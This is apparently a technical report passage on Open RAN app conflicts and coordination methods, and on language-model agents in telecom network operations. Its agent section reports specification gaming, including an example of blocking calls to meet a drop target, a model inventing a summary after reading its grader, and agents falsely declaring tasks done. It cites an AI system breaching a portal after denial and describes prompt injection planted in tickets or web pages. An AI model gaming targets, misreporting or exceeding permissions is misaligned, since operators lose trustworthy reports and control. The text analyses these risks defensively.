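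A load-balancing app raises B's offset by 4 dB when A has been above 80 per cent for 10 seconds. The wait is realistic, as *Inter-DU Load Balancing in an Experimental Over-the-Air 5G Open Radio Access Network* (2025) describes an app, tested with real radio transmissions, that read the load every second and also waited 10 seconds to avoid ping-pong. A second app, for handover tuning, reviews the handovers once a minute and resets the offset to 0 if more than 5 per cent of the phones that moved to B have bounced back to A.

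With no offset, a phone leaves A when B is 3 dB stronger and returns when A is 3 dB stronger, so the difference between the signals has to change by 6 dB before the phone goes back. The 4 dB offset lets a phone leave when B is up to 1 dB weaker than A. The rule for returning stays the same, so a change of only 2 dB, which a passing lorry can cause, can now send the phone back.

Suppose the offset moves 15 points of load to B, 12 per cent of the phones bounce, and the loads settle 5 seconds after each change. After a reset, the phones near the boundary settle on A again.

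| Time | Which app acts | Offset | Load of A, then B, once settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Neither | 0 dB | 85%, 45% |
| 10 s | Load balancing | 4 dB | 70%, 60% |
| 60 s | Handover tuning | 0 dB | 85%, 45% |
| 75 s | Load balancing | 4 dB | 70%, 60% |
| 120 s | Handover tuning | 0 dB | 85%, 45% |
| 135 s | Load balancing | 4 dB | 70%, 60% |

The pattern then repeats every minute. Cell A is overloaded for 15 seconds each time, and the offset changes 120 times an hour. Each change sends a group of phones through another handover, with some risk of a dropped call.

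The result depends a good deal on how quickly each app reacts. If the load-balancing app waits 10 minutes instead of 10 seconds, the offset changes only about 11 times an hour, but A is free of overload for only 55 seconds in every 11 minutes. If the handover app instead reviews its figures once an hour, A is overloaded for only 15 seconds an hour, but phones keep switching back and forth between cells for nearly all the rest. In effect, the faster app's goal takes priority, although the operator never ranked the two goals.

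Making the load-balancing app faster causes it to overshoot instead. If it acts on a reading every 2 seconds, it raises the offset by 4 dB at 2, 4 and 6 seconds, to a total of 12 dB, because the first change doesn't show in the load until second 7. If each 4 dB moves 15 percentage points of load from A to B, A ends up at 40 per cent and B at 90.

An offset of 2 dB might meet both apps' targets. It would leave A at about 77.5 per cent, and the signals would have to shift by 4 dB before a phone returned, which could keep the bouncing under the limit. Neither app sets this value, because one adds 4 dB and the other resets the offset to 0.

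### Why fixed rules worked better in 4G

In 4G, one vendor usually supplied the SON functions and could design them to avoid this conflict. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024), in *QACM*, describe one such design, which restricts the range of offsets that the load-balancing function may use. Another resolves the conflict between the two functions by comparing the handover ratio and the share of blocked calls with preset thresholds.

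Such solutions depend on knowing how the functions interact, and these interactions are hard to list in advance when there are learned functions and third-party apps. The survey adds that separately trained functions can work badly together even when each has a sensible policy. It also cites industry analysts who count more than 50 independent companies building apps for the controllers. An operator with 100 apps would have 4,950 pairs to consider.

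A fixed priority rule, such as "coverage beats energy saving", still works for any pair of conflicting apps that the operator has identified. But it rejects the losing app's command even when it would do no harm. The rule also ignores changing conditions, and Cinemre and colleagues stress that two apps may conflict in some conditions and coexist in others. If the losing app is still learning, it may also attribute the results of the winning app's action to its own rejected one.

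The survey found no basis in the published results for preferring either learned or rule-based coordination in general. It noted that researchers have tested simple priority rules on physical RIC platforms, while many of the graph-based models have been trained on synthetic data.

### Profiling apps before deployment

PACIFISTA tests apps for conflicts before they reach the network. The PACIFISTA paper demonstrates the problem on a testbed with 50 resource blocks, using one app that maximises the throughput of a broadband slice and another that saves energy. Alone, the first delivered a median of about 4 Mbit/s, and the second used only about 5 blocks. When both ran together, the allocation swung back and forth. Throughput fell to about half of what the first app achieved alone, and the slice used more blocks than under the energy-saving app alone, so neither app met its goal. Even apps with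 similar goals could reduce users' throughput by 16 per cent.

The tool runs each app in a sandbox, such as an emulator, under a set of conditions that specify traffic, movement and radio quality. It records how often the app chooses each value of a setting and what happens to the indicators, with at least 3,000 samples per app and slice in the published tests. Let $F_1(x)$ be the share of the time that the first app's value is at or below $x$, and $F_2(x)$ the same for the second app. The tool compares the two with

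$$D_{\text{KS}} = \max_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)| \qquad \text{and} \qquad D_{\text{INT}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\int |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|\,dx}$$

where $L$ is the width of the range. The first measure shows whether the apps differ, and the second how far apart they are. If one app always assigns 10 blocks and the other always 12, $D_{\text{KS}}$ is 1, the same as for 10 and 40 blocks. Over a range of 50 blocks, $D_{\text{INT}}$ is 0.2 in the first case and 0.77 in the second.

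The operator sets a tolerance between 0 and 1 and ranks the apps. The tool admits them in order of rank and rejects any app whose conflict score with an already admitted app is above the tolerance. In a test with five apps on the broadband slice, the first app's conflicts with the other four scored 0.21, 0.35, 0.33 and 0.59. If the first app has the highest rank and the tolerance is 0.3, the tool admits only the second app alongside it.

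By default, the scores compare indicators and ignore differences in settings, which avoids needless refusals. For example, two of the apps chose very different numbers of blocks for a low-delay slice, but the slice had so little traffic that the amount of data waiting to be sent hardly differed (a distance of 0.01).

The method's main limitation is that it can only admit or refuse an app, not search for a setting that would suit both apps. The accuracy of the profiles also depends on the sandbox, which a later section discusses, and an app that keeps learning after deployment may stop matching its profile.

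### Detection and priority inside the controller

Other designs look for conflicts while the apps run. The near-real-time RIC intercepts every control command before it reaches a base station and groups the commands by cell and parameter. Two different values for the same parameter are a direct conflict. To detect indirect conflicts, the RIC needs a list of parameters that act together, such as tilt and offset. Engineers usually have to write this list, and an independent vendor may not disclose enough about its app to complete it. To detect implicit conflicts, the RIC waits until an indicator crosses its limit, then searches the log of recent changes for a likely cause.

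Engineers have tried a priority rule of this kind with real phones. Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, used a test centre near Washington, DC, that the O-RAN ALLIANCE has approved. One indoor base station served three Samsung phones on two slices, A and B. Two xApps set the split of resource blocks every 10 seconds. One always divided the blocks evenly. The other favoured slice A, giving it a share of

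$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{U_A}{U} + \frac{1}{S}\right)$$

where $U_A$ of the $U$ phones are on slice A and $S$ is the number of slices. With one phone on each slice, this comes to a half, so the apps agree. After a minute a third phone joined slice A, and the share became $\frac{1}{2}(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{2})$, or about 58 per cent. The two apps then disagreed by only 8 percentage points.

In ten runs without conflict handling, the phones' download speeds fluctuated. In one run, the speed of the phone on slice B varied between about 10 and 24 Mbit/s. In ten more runs, the RIC rejected every conflicting command from the even-split app. The average standard deviation of the speeds fell by 78 per cent, from 2.964 to 0.649 Mbit/s. Mean speed rose from 14.2 to 15.1 Mbit/s, but this increase is small compared with the differences between runs.

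The trial is good evidence that a direct conflict can disturb real radio service, and that software can stop it. The swings were larger than the disagreement explains, because slice B's share moved only between 42 and 50 per cent. Repeated reconfiguration may itself have disturbed the phones. The trial had no runs with the favoured app alone, so it doesn't show whether rejecting the other app's commands is better than uninstalling that app.

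### Compromise values

QACM picks the value of the contested setting that keeps the most apps at or above their quality thresholds. For each candidate value, a model predicts every app's indicator and converts it to a utility, a score on a common scale. The operator can give preferred apps more weight.

An earlier approach by the same researchers maximised the product of the utilities. Suppose two apps each need a utility of 0.5. One candidate value gives them 0.9 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.55. The products are 0.36 and 0.33, so the earlier approach picks the first value and leaves one app below its threshold. QACM picks the second value, which satisfies both apps. In the offset example, QACM would settle on 2 dB if the predictions were right.

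The difficulty is making those predictions. The main case studies used five synthetic apps with utilities defined by formulas, and QACM's developers added a radio simulation of a direct conflict. *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (2024), which applies the method to a handover app and an energy-saving app, calls for better prediction models and trials in real networks. Cinemre and colleagues doubt that anyone can predict the indicators reliably for every combination of active apps.

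Bargaining methods have another weakness if the apps report their own utilities, because a vendor can gain by exaggerating. The survey describes a five-cell simulation in which one function's false reports lowered overall performance by 10 per cent. None of the 106 papers used a mechanism that makes honest reporting the best strategy for an app.

Some researchers avoid bargaining by training the apps together, so that each learns to allow for the other. This requires rival vendors to cooperate, and adding a new app may require retraining. Cinemre and colleagues instead train a scheduler that picks which finished apps should be active in the current conditions. In their simulation of a power app and a resource-block app, the total transmission rate was highest when the scheduler could also choose simple baseline apps.

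*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) suggests letting conflicting controllers revise their decisions within a limited time. This suits slow loops, which have time for several rounds of messages. The design still leaves open how to set priorities and how to reverse a change efficiently.

### Waiting times and dead bands

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, limit when an app may act without examining how it decides. Their test network had real 5G software, simulated radio, and one cell with 51 resource blocks and two slices. One app limits delay in the first slice by adding 2 blocks to the slice's share whenever the delay exceeds 18 milliseconds. The other saves energy by lowering a cap on the total number of blocks in use whenever less than 72 per cent of the blocks allowed under the cap are busy. Lowering the cap raises that percentage even if traffic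 doesn't increase. Both apps follow simple written rules, so any instability comes from their interaction.

An arbiter checks every proposed change against three conditions:

- The slices' shares must fit under the cap, and the first slice must keep a minimum share.
- Nobody may have changed the same setting in the past 8 seconds.
- The change must be at least 1 block. This is the dead band, a range within which differences are too small to act on.

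The waiting time has to exceed the loop delay, the time between a decision and the first measurement that reflects it. The researchers estimated this delay at about 7 seconds, mostly the 5 seconds between an app's decisions. Without the wait, an app can repeat a step before the first one has shown any effect, as the fast load-balancing app did on its way to 12 dB. The researchers argue that if two apps also have ranked goals and a finite set of possible settings, the changes must eventually stop.

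The table gives averages over five runs of six minutes.

| | No apps | Delay app alone | Both apps | Both apps with arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing in the cap after settling (blocks) | 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| Time windows in which slice 1 missed its delay target | 82.8% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 92.9% |
| Time windows in which slice 2 missed its throughput target | 0.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 0.3% |

The arbiter nearly eliminated the swings and protected the second slice. The first slice, which the delay app was supposed to help, did worst with the arbiter. The simulated radio kept its delay high in every run, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang could not fully explain the difference.

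The results support waiting times less than the design suggests. Of the 548 proposals the arbiter rejected, 537 failed the first condition, a plain limit on the shares; 11 came too soon after another change, and none fell within the dead band. The second slice also did worse with the delay app alone than with both apps running, so a large part of the harm came from one app's unrestricted objective and not from a conflict.

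In the offset example, a waiting time of 8 seconds would prevent the rise to 12 dB. It would not end the one-minute cycle, because both apps in that cycle already act on up-to-date figures. Ending the cycle would require ranking the two goals or setting a compromise value.

### Deciding when to intervene

Some conflicts do no harm and others end without intervention, but all these methods assume that the operator should resolve a conflict once the software finds it. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, November 2026) tested a rule for whether to tolerate, defer or resolve each conflict. In its simulation of 13 base stations and 117 users, a coverage app requested more transmit power while an energy-saving app requested less, and each made a decision every half second.

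The rule predicts the weakest signal in the cell after the next step as $\hat r = r + \Delta$, where $r$ is the current value and $\Delta$ the sum of the requested power changes. It then adds an error margin $q$, measured from earlier prediction errors, that should cover 95 per cent of cases. In the simulation $q$ was 3.36 dB. With a minimum signal $T$ of −95 dBm, the rule is:

- If $\hat r - q \ge T$, even a pessimistic prediction is acceptable, so both commands go ahead.
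- If $\hat r + q < T$, even an optimistic prediction is too weak, so the rule blocks or reduces the power cut.
- Otherwise it holds back the power cut and waits for the next measurement, for at most two cycles, then treats the conflict as one to resolve.

Suppose the coverage app requests +1 dB and the energy app requests −1 dB, so that $\hat r = r$. The rule allows both requests at −90 dBm, defers at −95 dBm, and intervenes at −102 dBm. When it intervenes, it permits as much of the power cut as the prediction allows, which at −92.5 dBm, after two deferrals, is 14 per cent of the requested cut.

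| Averages over 20 runs | No conflict handling | Coverage app always wins | Triage rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput (Mbit/s) | 68.4 | 76.8 | 80.2 |
| Radio energy (joules) | 4,513 | 4,426 | 4,396 |
| Decisions with the signal below the minimum | 92.8% | 78.5% | 58.2% |

In one run with 400 conflicts, the priority rule intervened in all of them and the triage rule in 280, 30 per cent fewer. The triage rule deferred another 101 and tolerated 19. A deferral also holds back the energy app's command, and if deferrals count as interventions, the reduction is less than 5 per cent. The triage rule cut energy use by under 1 per cent compared with the priority rule.

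Puzzlingly, the triage rule left the signal too weak less often than the priority rule, even though it allows some power cuts that the priority rule blocks. The study attributes this to how the triage rule manages each intervention, but that doesn't explain how allowing more cuts could strengthen the signal. The simulation also used a very simple prediction, and the triage rule makes fewer clear decisions when the error margin is wider. When the researchers reclassified the same reports, the share of clear decisions fell from 88.5 per cent with a margin of 3.36 dB to 14 per cent with a margin of 12 dB.

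### Missing data and missing checks

Of the survey's 106 papers, 71 are on Open RAN. Of these, 41 rely on simulation and 19 on a controller or testbed, usually with one cell and a few phones. In the work closest to a live network, researchers used historical data from about 800 4G cells to predict the effects of configuration changes without applying any.

Labelled conflict data are scarce, and none of the three kinds of conflict has a shared benchmark. Conflicts are hard to label because a change in traffic or radio conditions can lower an indicator in much the same way as a conflict. Researchers can create conflicts deliberately and label those, but this limits how large and realistic the data can be. One dataset has 22.6 million labelled events, but it covers a different fault, in which control messages arrive in the wrong order. Most detectors trained on it scored almost the same as a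 program that always reports a fault.

The evidence is weakest for implicit conflicts. Wadud and colleagues found no study that covered every step on a physical RIC, from noticing an unexpected side effect to finding the app responsible, correcting it and confirming that the network had recovered.

Checks after a conflict is resolved are also rare for the other two kinds. Most papers stop once the software has chosen a response, but an operator also needs to know whether the base station applied the change, whether the change improved the indicators, and whether the conflict has returned. Entel Peru's daily comparison does part of this for a single system. With several apps active, a worse day doesn't show which of them caused it. One method in the survey ranks the likely causes using the timing of the changes and a comparison of affected and unaffected cells. When the evidence can't separate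 two rApps, the method attributes the problem to both.

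## Language-model agents in network operations

When service gets worse while several apps are changing settings, somebody has to work out which change caused it. Operators have begun to give this job to network agents, which are systems built around a language model that read network data, plan a series of steps, and call software tools to diagnose or change the network. An xApp uses measurements in a fixed format to choose values for a few settings. An agent can also read a customer's complaint or a vendor's manual and write any command its tools accept. This lets it work on faults that nobody wrote a rule for, but also make mistakes that an xApp can't.

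### One radio fault, step by step

The NGMN Alliance describes a fault-handling hierarchy in which a coordinating agent hands tasks to specialist agents for the RAN and the core. The example below uses an invented fault but largely follows that workflow.

Cell A covers one end of a road bridge and cell B the other. On Tuesday night an engineer lowers B's handover offset from 0 to −3 dB to keep load away from B. With a margin of 5 dB, a phone on A used to become a candidate for handover when B was 5 dB stronger than A. Now B has to be 8 dB stronger, and a phone in a moving car loses A's signal before that happens. Callers start to complain on Wednesday.

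1. A complaint arrives as a ticket. The coordinating agent reads that calls cut out on the bridge and asks the RAN fault agent to find out why.
2. The fault agent retrieves context. The language model knows a lot about 5G in general but nothing about this bridge, so it needs the list of nearby cells, their alarms, the week's KPIs and the log of recent changes. Failed handovers from A to B have risen from 1 to 9 per cent since Tuesday.
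3. It plans. A broken transmitter, interference or a changed setting could each explain the figures, and it decides which to check first.
4. It calls tools. One reads the alarms and finds none. Another reads the offset and returns −3 dB. The agent reports the offset as the likely cause, with moderate confidence.
5. Because the RAN agent is unsure, the coordinating agent asks the core agent whether the voice systems failed at the same times. They did not. If the two agents had reported different causes, the coordinating agent would have had to choose between them.
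6. The fault agent proposes setting the offset back to 0, perhaps after trying the change on a simulated copy of the network. An engineer approves it, or the operator's policy allows it without approval.
7. A tool sends the new value over the O1 interface. The agent waits for fresh measurements and compares the failure rate with the earlier one.

The final check is necessary because a base station accepts any offset in the permitted range, even a wrong one. It also takes time. At night, with 40 handovers an hour, an agent should expect 0.6 failures in ten minutes if the fault is still there and fewer than 0.1 if it is gone, so ten minutes without a failure is only weak evidence of a fix.

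### What operators use and who approves changes

Deutsche Telekom has the best-documented agent system in a live mobile network. Its RAN Guardian, built with Google's Gemini models, has prepared the radio network in Germany for crowds since November 2025. According to the operator's announcement that month, published by Geelen, one agent searches public sources such as online directories and social media for upcoming events and estimates their size and location. Another assesses whether nearby antennas can handle the load, monitors them and recommends measures. A third carries them out, for example by reallocating capacity or adjusting the configuration, and documents the results.

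*Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience* (Geelen, 2026), the operator's next account, reports more than 100 corrective actions in the first month, all triggered autonomously at Christmas markets. During the Carnival season in February 2026, the system identified about 130 events and checked the 611 mobile sites serving them. Only five sites reached peak load, and the agent adjusted those. It therefore spent most of its work on checking and had few chances to make a harmful adjustment. Deutsche Telekom gives no figure for actions that engineers reversed or that made service worse. Its estimates of the time saved also vary. The first announcement describes a cut from about an hour to a few minutes, and the second describes a cut from hours to about a minute.

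It is not entirely clear how far the RAN Guardian acts alone. BTW Media, a technology news site, describes the third agent as executing "approved recommendations", while the operator calls the actions autonomous. Both descriptions can be true if engineers approve a set of measures in advance and the agent decides when to apply them.

Deutsche Telekom is extending its use of agents beyond the radio access network (RAN). In March 2026 it presented MINDR, a group of agents that compare data from the RAN, the core and the transport network to find out why a service is failing. The company planned the first production releases for later that year. According to TM Forum, the system gave root causes and suggested repairs at the Mobile World Congress trade fair. *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the operator wanted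 to move from single uses towards increasingly autonomous networks, with human approval for critical changes.

The usefulness of human checks depends largely on which changes count as critical. Resetting one offset on a bridge probably isn't critical, while changing a core router that serves a whole region is. If the agent decides which changes are critical, a misjudgement can remove the human check from a change that needs it, so the decision should follow a written rule outside the agent.

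Philippe Ensarguet, vice-president for cloud and software engineering at the French operator Orange, describes a similar path in RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026). It has four stages: agents first assist people, then recommend actions, then act within defined boundaries, and eventually coordinate operations across the network. The RAN Guardian is already at the third stage for one narrow job. Other projects are less advanced. For example, Telefónica's German company and the supplier Blue Planet have shown agents that help design 5G slices, but only as a proof of concept (Computer Weekly, *Blue Planet, Telefónica unveil AI-powered 5G slicing design proof of concept*, 2026). The NGMN Alliance expects the industry to move from isolated trials to working deployments over the next few years, starting with bounded tasks that people can supervise.

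### How well agents configure networks

Public tests of agents mostly use ordinary routers, not base stations. The results are relevant to mobile operators, which run many routers to connect their sites and core systems, but they do not show how well an agent would set a handover offset on a base station.

*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in emulated networks of several routers. Each agent received a request in plain language, such as sending traffic for certain addresses by a particular path, and had 20 turns to carry it out. It could read the current configuration, apply commands, run diagnostic commands, wait, or declare the task finished. An agent passed only if the network's behavior then met every one of a set of hidden tests. There were 480 tasks, consisting of 96 types with five variants each. The table shows five of the eight combinations tested. "Reasoning"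 means that the model worked through the problem at length before each action.

| Model | Passed | Declared finished, correctly | Declared finished, wrongly | Ran out of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, no reasoning | 85.2% | 73.1% | 3.3% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning | 73.8% | 69.2% | 9.8% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 79.4% | 67.5% | 7.9% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 42.1% | 37.9% | 40.0% | 20.8% |
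| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 9.4% | 9.4% | 46.0% | 44.6% |

The pass rate does not show how often an agent misjudges its own work. When the best agent declared a task finished, it was wrong about 4 per cent of the time. Qwen3-32B, a model small enough for an operator to run on its own computers, was wrong about half the time. Agents also often failed to recognise that they had finished a task. The best agent passed 85.2 per cent of tasks but correctly declared only 73.1 per cent finished, so in 12 per cent of tasks it had already produced a correct network but kept working until its turns ran out.

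Reasoning improved the small models' performance but worsened that of the largest. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes issued several actions in one turn, which the test did not allow. In 7.9 per cent of tasks, it responded to the resulting error message by declaring the task finished without having configured anything. This does the operator little harm if a person is watching, but considerable harm if the next agent accepts the declaration without checking it.

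The pass rates may be somewhat too high because Liu and colleagues tested for unwanted behaviour only where the request explicitly forbade it. A configuration could therefore pass and still cut off some part of the network that no test covered.

A test at ETH Zürich measured that kind of damage directly. Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, generated 231 broken networks with 20 to 754 routers and between one and eight faults each. The model received the network's layout, a list of symptoms and the configuration files, which averaged 16,000 lines. On average, less than half a per cent of the lines had anything to do with the faults. The model had to find the faulty routers, explain the cause and write the repair. Software then calculated where traffic would flow in the repaired network. If $F$ is the number of broken requirements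 that the repair fixed, $U$ the number it left broken and $R$ the number that had worked before and that the repair broke, the scores are

$$\text{fix score} = \frac{F}{F+U+R} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{regression rate} = \frac{R}{F+U+R}$$

If a repair fixes 90 of 100 broken requirements and breaks 20 others, its fix score is 90/120, or 75 per cent, and its regression rate is 20/120, or about 17 per cent.

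| Model | Fix score | Regression rate | Networks fully repaired with no new damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.8% | 8.6% | 25.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.4% | 11.3% | 24.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 44.2% | 3.5% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.4% | 5.3% | 22.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.2% | 13.9% | 18.6% |

Claude 4.5 Opus fully repaired almost as many networks as GPT-5.2 and did less than half as much new damage. An operator would probably prefer it, although its fix score is well below GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 scored 76.8 per cent for its diagnoses, as graded by other language models, and 25.5 per cent for complete repairs. This gap is a good reason to let agents diagnose faults before letting them change anything.

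Models usually did better with the whole network's configuration than with only the files that contained the faults, presumably because a repair has to be compatible with the surrounding routers. When Protogeros and colleagues let the models pick the files themselves, Gemini 3 Flash found 68 per cent of the faulty routers and its fix score fell by 4.7 percentage points, while GPT-5 mini found 83 per cent and its score rose by 5.7 points.

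The best results in the two tests, 85 and 25 per cent, are consistent because the test conditions differed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked on small networks and could test and correct each change. The ETH models wrote one repair for a large network, usually with several faults, and could not test it. The difference in models also explains some of the gap. *NetAgentBench*, another benchmark from 2026, is likewise based on the view that agents need testing over many turns, because a network changes while they work on it (*NetAgentBench* (2026)). Stronger models than any of these were available by late 2026, so current agents probably do better.

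Research on radio faults has concentrated on diagnosis. In *Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks*, Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2025), mostly at Huawei, built TeleLogs, a set of annotated 5G troubleshooting problems. Existing open-source reasoning models did poorly on it, while models further trained on the domain did much better, including on randomised versions of the problems. *TN-AutoRCA* (2025) covers diagnosis from alarms and gives the model a graph of the equipment and its connections. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)*, Zhou, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) still found that models without such support often invent facts and reason unstably. Their method, which ties the model's reasoning to network evidence, improved accuracy and consistency on TeleLogs and TelecomTS, another 5G dataset.

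### Plausible commands and misread requests

Invalid commands are the easiest mistakes to catch because the router or base station rejects them, while valid commands that do the wrong thing are harder to detect. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to combine several routes into a single summary route in a network that used RIP, an old routing protocol. The agent applied a workaround meant for two other protocols. The summary route never appeared, and the extra changes disturbed settings that the task required.

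The handover offset can cause a similar error because its sign convention varies between systems. An agent may follow the wrong manual and set an offset with the wrong sign, which the base station will accept.

Requests in plain language are another source of error. The NGMN Alliance distinguishes an intent, which is a lasting statement such as keeping delay at 15 milliseconds, from the short-lived goals that an agent derives from it as conditions change. That example doesn't specify whether 15 milliseconds is an average or a limit for each user, or whether the agent may slow other customers to achieve it. An engineer would ask, but an agent may pick the wrong reading and carry out every later step correctly for that reading. If it also checks the result against the same reading, the check will succeed despite the error.

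### Instructions hidden in tickets and logs

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Someone who can write part of that material can therefore try to insert their own instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. In the bridge example, a malicious customer could add a line to the complaint claiming that engineers have already agreed to set every offset at the site to −15 dB. An engineer would ignore the line, but an agent might treat it as part of its task or as evidence about the cause.

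This attack needs none of the access that the attacks on xApps required. An attacker could put text in a customer complaint, in a device name that may appear in logs, or on a web page, since some agents read the open web. The RAN Guardian starts by gathering information from social media and online directories, so a fake festival listing might lead it to prepare a site for a nonexistent crowd, even without a hidden instruction. Geelen reports that the agent automatically verifies this information but does not explain how. The damage in this case would be small because the agent's task is narrow. TM Forum lists prompt injection among the risks of agents in telecom operations but cites no case in a live network.

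Operators can limit the harm by using separate agents to read outside text and to change the network, with only the second able to make changes and the first passing on only structured fields, such as location and fault type. The ticket could still mislead the agents about what is wrong, but it could no longer specify an offset.

### Tools with too much permission

An agent that only diagnoses faults does not need to change settings. In NetConfArena, reading a configuration, running a diagnostic command and applying a change are separate actions, and an operator could give a diagnostic agent only the first two. In practice, a single management-system account often allows all three.

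Telling an agent not to use a tool is a much weaker safeguard than withholding the tool. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) cites an AI system that got into an Australian government portal after the portal denied its first request. The system that receives a command should therefore check that the agent has permission to issue it, and refuse if it doesn't, however good the agent's reason sounds.

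### Errors passed from agent to agent

Dividing work between agents can make errors more likely. If four agents work in sequence and each is right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain is right only $0.95^4$, or about 81 per cent, of the time. Later agents may catch an earlier error, but they often lack the evidence to do so. If the RAN agent reports "the offset is the likely cause, moderate confidence", the next agent may pass on the cause without the uncertainty, so the engineer who approves the change reads a firm diagnosis.

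Deutsche Telekom says agents can validate each other's results. This works best when the checking agent reads different data or applies a fixed rule. If both agents use the same language model and the same summary of the fault, they are likely to make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that the result is correct.

### Meeting the letter of a task

Agents can also game their tasks, as reinforcement-learning controllers can game a reward. Suppose an agent must bring the share of dropped calls on the bridge below 1 per cent. It could meet that target by blocking new calls on the two cells for an hour, because blocked calls don't count as dropped. If a manager judges it by the number of open tickets, it could mark the ticket as resolved without fixing the problem.

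No test of specification gaming exists for network agents, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) studied it in eight other settings. All the leading models tested sometimes took an unintended action that scored well. Grok 4 did so most often and two Claude models least often. In one setting, a model had to complete a list of tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 looked at the scoring program, noticed that it checked only the format, and invented a summary of an article that did not exist. The equivalent in a network would be an agent confidently reporting a root cause for a fault whose log is missing.

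In four pairs of open models, the version trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks gamed its specification 32 to 170 per cent more often than the version without this training. Allowing a model to give up, or telling it not to exploit a particular weakness, reduced the behaviour substantially but did not end it. Operators can adopt both measures with little effort. An agent should be able to hand a fault to an engineer without the system scoring this as a failure, and the final measurements should come from a source the agent does not control.

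### Identity, permissions and a record of what happened

The NGMN Alliance's report proposes safeguards for agents. Each agent should have a provable identity that stays the same for its lifetime, so that its history remains attached to it. It should receive only the permissions its task requires, when it needs them, and these should expire after a set time. One filter should check requests before a policy engine handles them, and another should check the resulting commands before they reach live equipment, to catch anything the model has hallucinated. Agents would also build up reputation scores that determine how much they may do. The report acknowledges that an agent that keeps learning may no longer pass a certification it once passed.

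The Alliance also compared this list with existing standards and open-source projects and found twelve gaps. Several bear directly on the failures above:

- The industry has no widely adopted protocol, with shared meanings, that would let agents from different vendors work together.
- No standard covers how agents share context, so agents for the RAN and the core may act on different pictures of the same fault.
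- Current frameworks don't define how to manage an agent's identity across network domains.
- They say too little about how engineers receive escalations and override an agent while it is working.

The remaining gaps range from testing and certification to controlling the cost of running language models.

TM Forum's members are working on the first three in projects called Catalysts. One Catalyst, Agent Fabric, extends A2A, an open protocol through which agents exchange messages. The telecom extension, A2A-T, defines what the messages mean, so that one vendor's agent interprets a task from another vendor's agent as intended. It adds formats for tasks, event reports, and negotiating whether a request is feasible before it is carried out.

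According to TM Forum, there is currently no consistent evidence trail when one agent hands work to another. Agent Fabric records every exchange between vendors, and the agent responsible, in a log that nobody can alter. A gateway blocks free-text commands between agents, and the agents follow procedures that the operator approved in advance, so people do not approve each action. This prevents many invented commands but removes some of the benefit of using a language model, because an engineer must still handle any fault that has no approved procedure.

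A second Catalyst, on zero-trust agents, checks every action against policy while the agent runs and keeps evidence of critical actions. Under zero trust, a system verifies each request, even from inside its own network. TM Forum lists impostor agents and agents that drift beyond their task among the risks the project addresses.

| Mechanism | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's record of its own actions | Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian | In live use |
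| Human approval for critical changes | Deutsche Telekom | Part of its plan for network-wide agents |
| Agent registry, orchestration software and A2A-T | TM Forum's Agent Fabric | Working open-source code |
| Audit log across vendors | TM Forum's Agent Fabric | Demonstrated in June 2026 |
| Identity and policy checks on every action | TM Forum's zero-trust project | Demonstrated in 2026 |
| Expiring permissions and reputation scores | NGMN Alliance | Proposal |

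Even the basic A2A protocol may not be ready everywhere. Deutsche Telekom intends to use it in MINDR "subject to its availability", a condition that TelecomTV's *DT, Google Cloud expand agentic AI collaboration with MINDR* (2026) identified as an open question. Pedro Garcia Parra, Telefónica's director of autonomous networks, says that Agent Fabric makes level 4 autonomy in production "achievable today". The evidence so far is a demonstration of three scenarios, along with the project team's own estimate that faults could be resolved up to 80 per cent faster.

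These mechanisms would help most after something has gone wrong. On the bridge, the log would record which agent proposed the new offset, what the core agent had reported and who approved the change. It would not flag that the value had the wrong sign, and identity checks would not stop a properly approved agent that had been misled by a planted sentence in a ticket. Catching those errors requires testing the change itself.

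## How one wrong change spreads through a network

Four large mobile outages since 2022 began with a planned change that nobody had tested properly. They hit Rogers in Canada, AT&T in the United States, and Optus and Telstra in Australia. The published investigations attributed the outages to wrong configurations, weak procedures and missing safeguards, and none identified a learned controller as a cause. A bad change made by a learned controller would spread through the same systems, and probably faster.

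### How Telstra came to depend on one clock

Telstra's outage of 8 July 2026 started with a clock. Computers in a network keep the same time by getting it from servers over the Network Time Protocol (NTP). Each server has a stratum, the number of steps between it and a reference clock such as an atomic clock or a GPS receiver. The reference clock is stratum 0, a server connected directly to it is stratum 1, and a server that takes its time from that one is stratum 2. A computer with several sources chooses between them mainly by how well they agree and how precise they are, and also by stratum.

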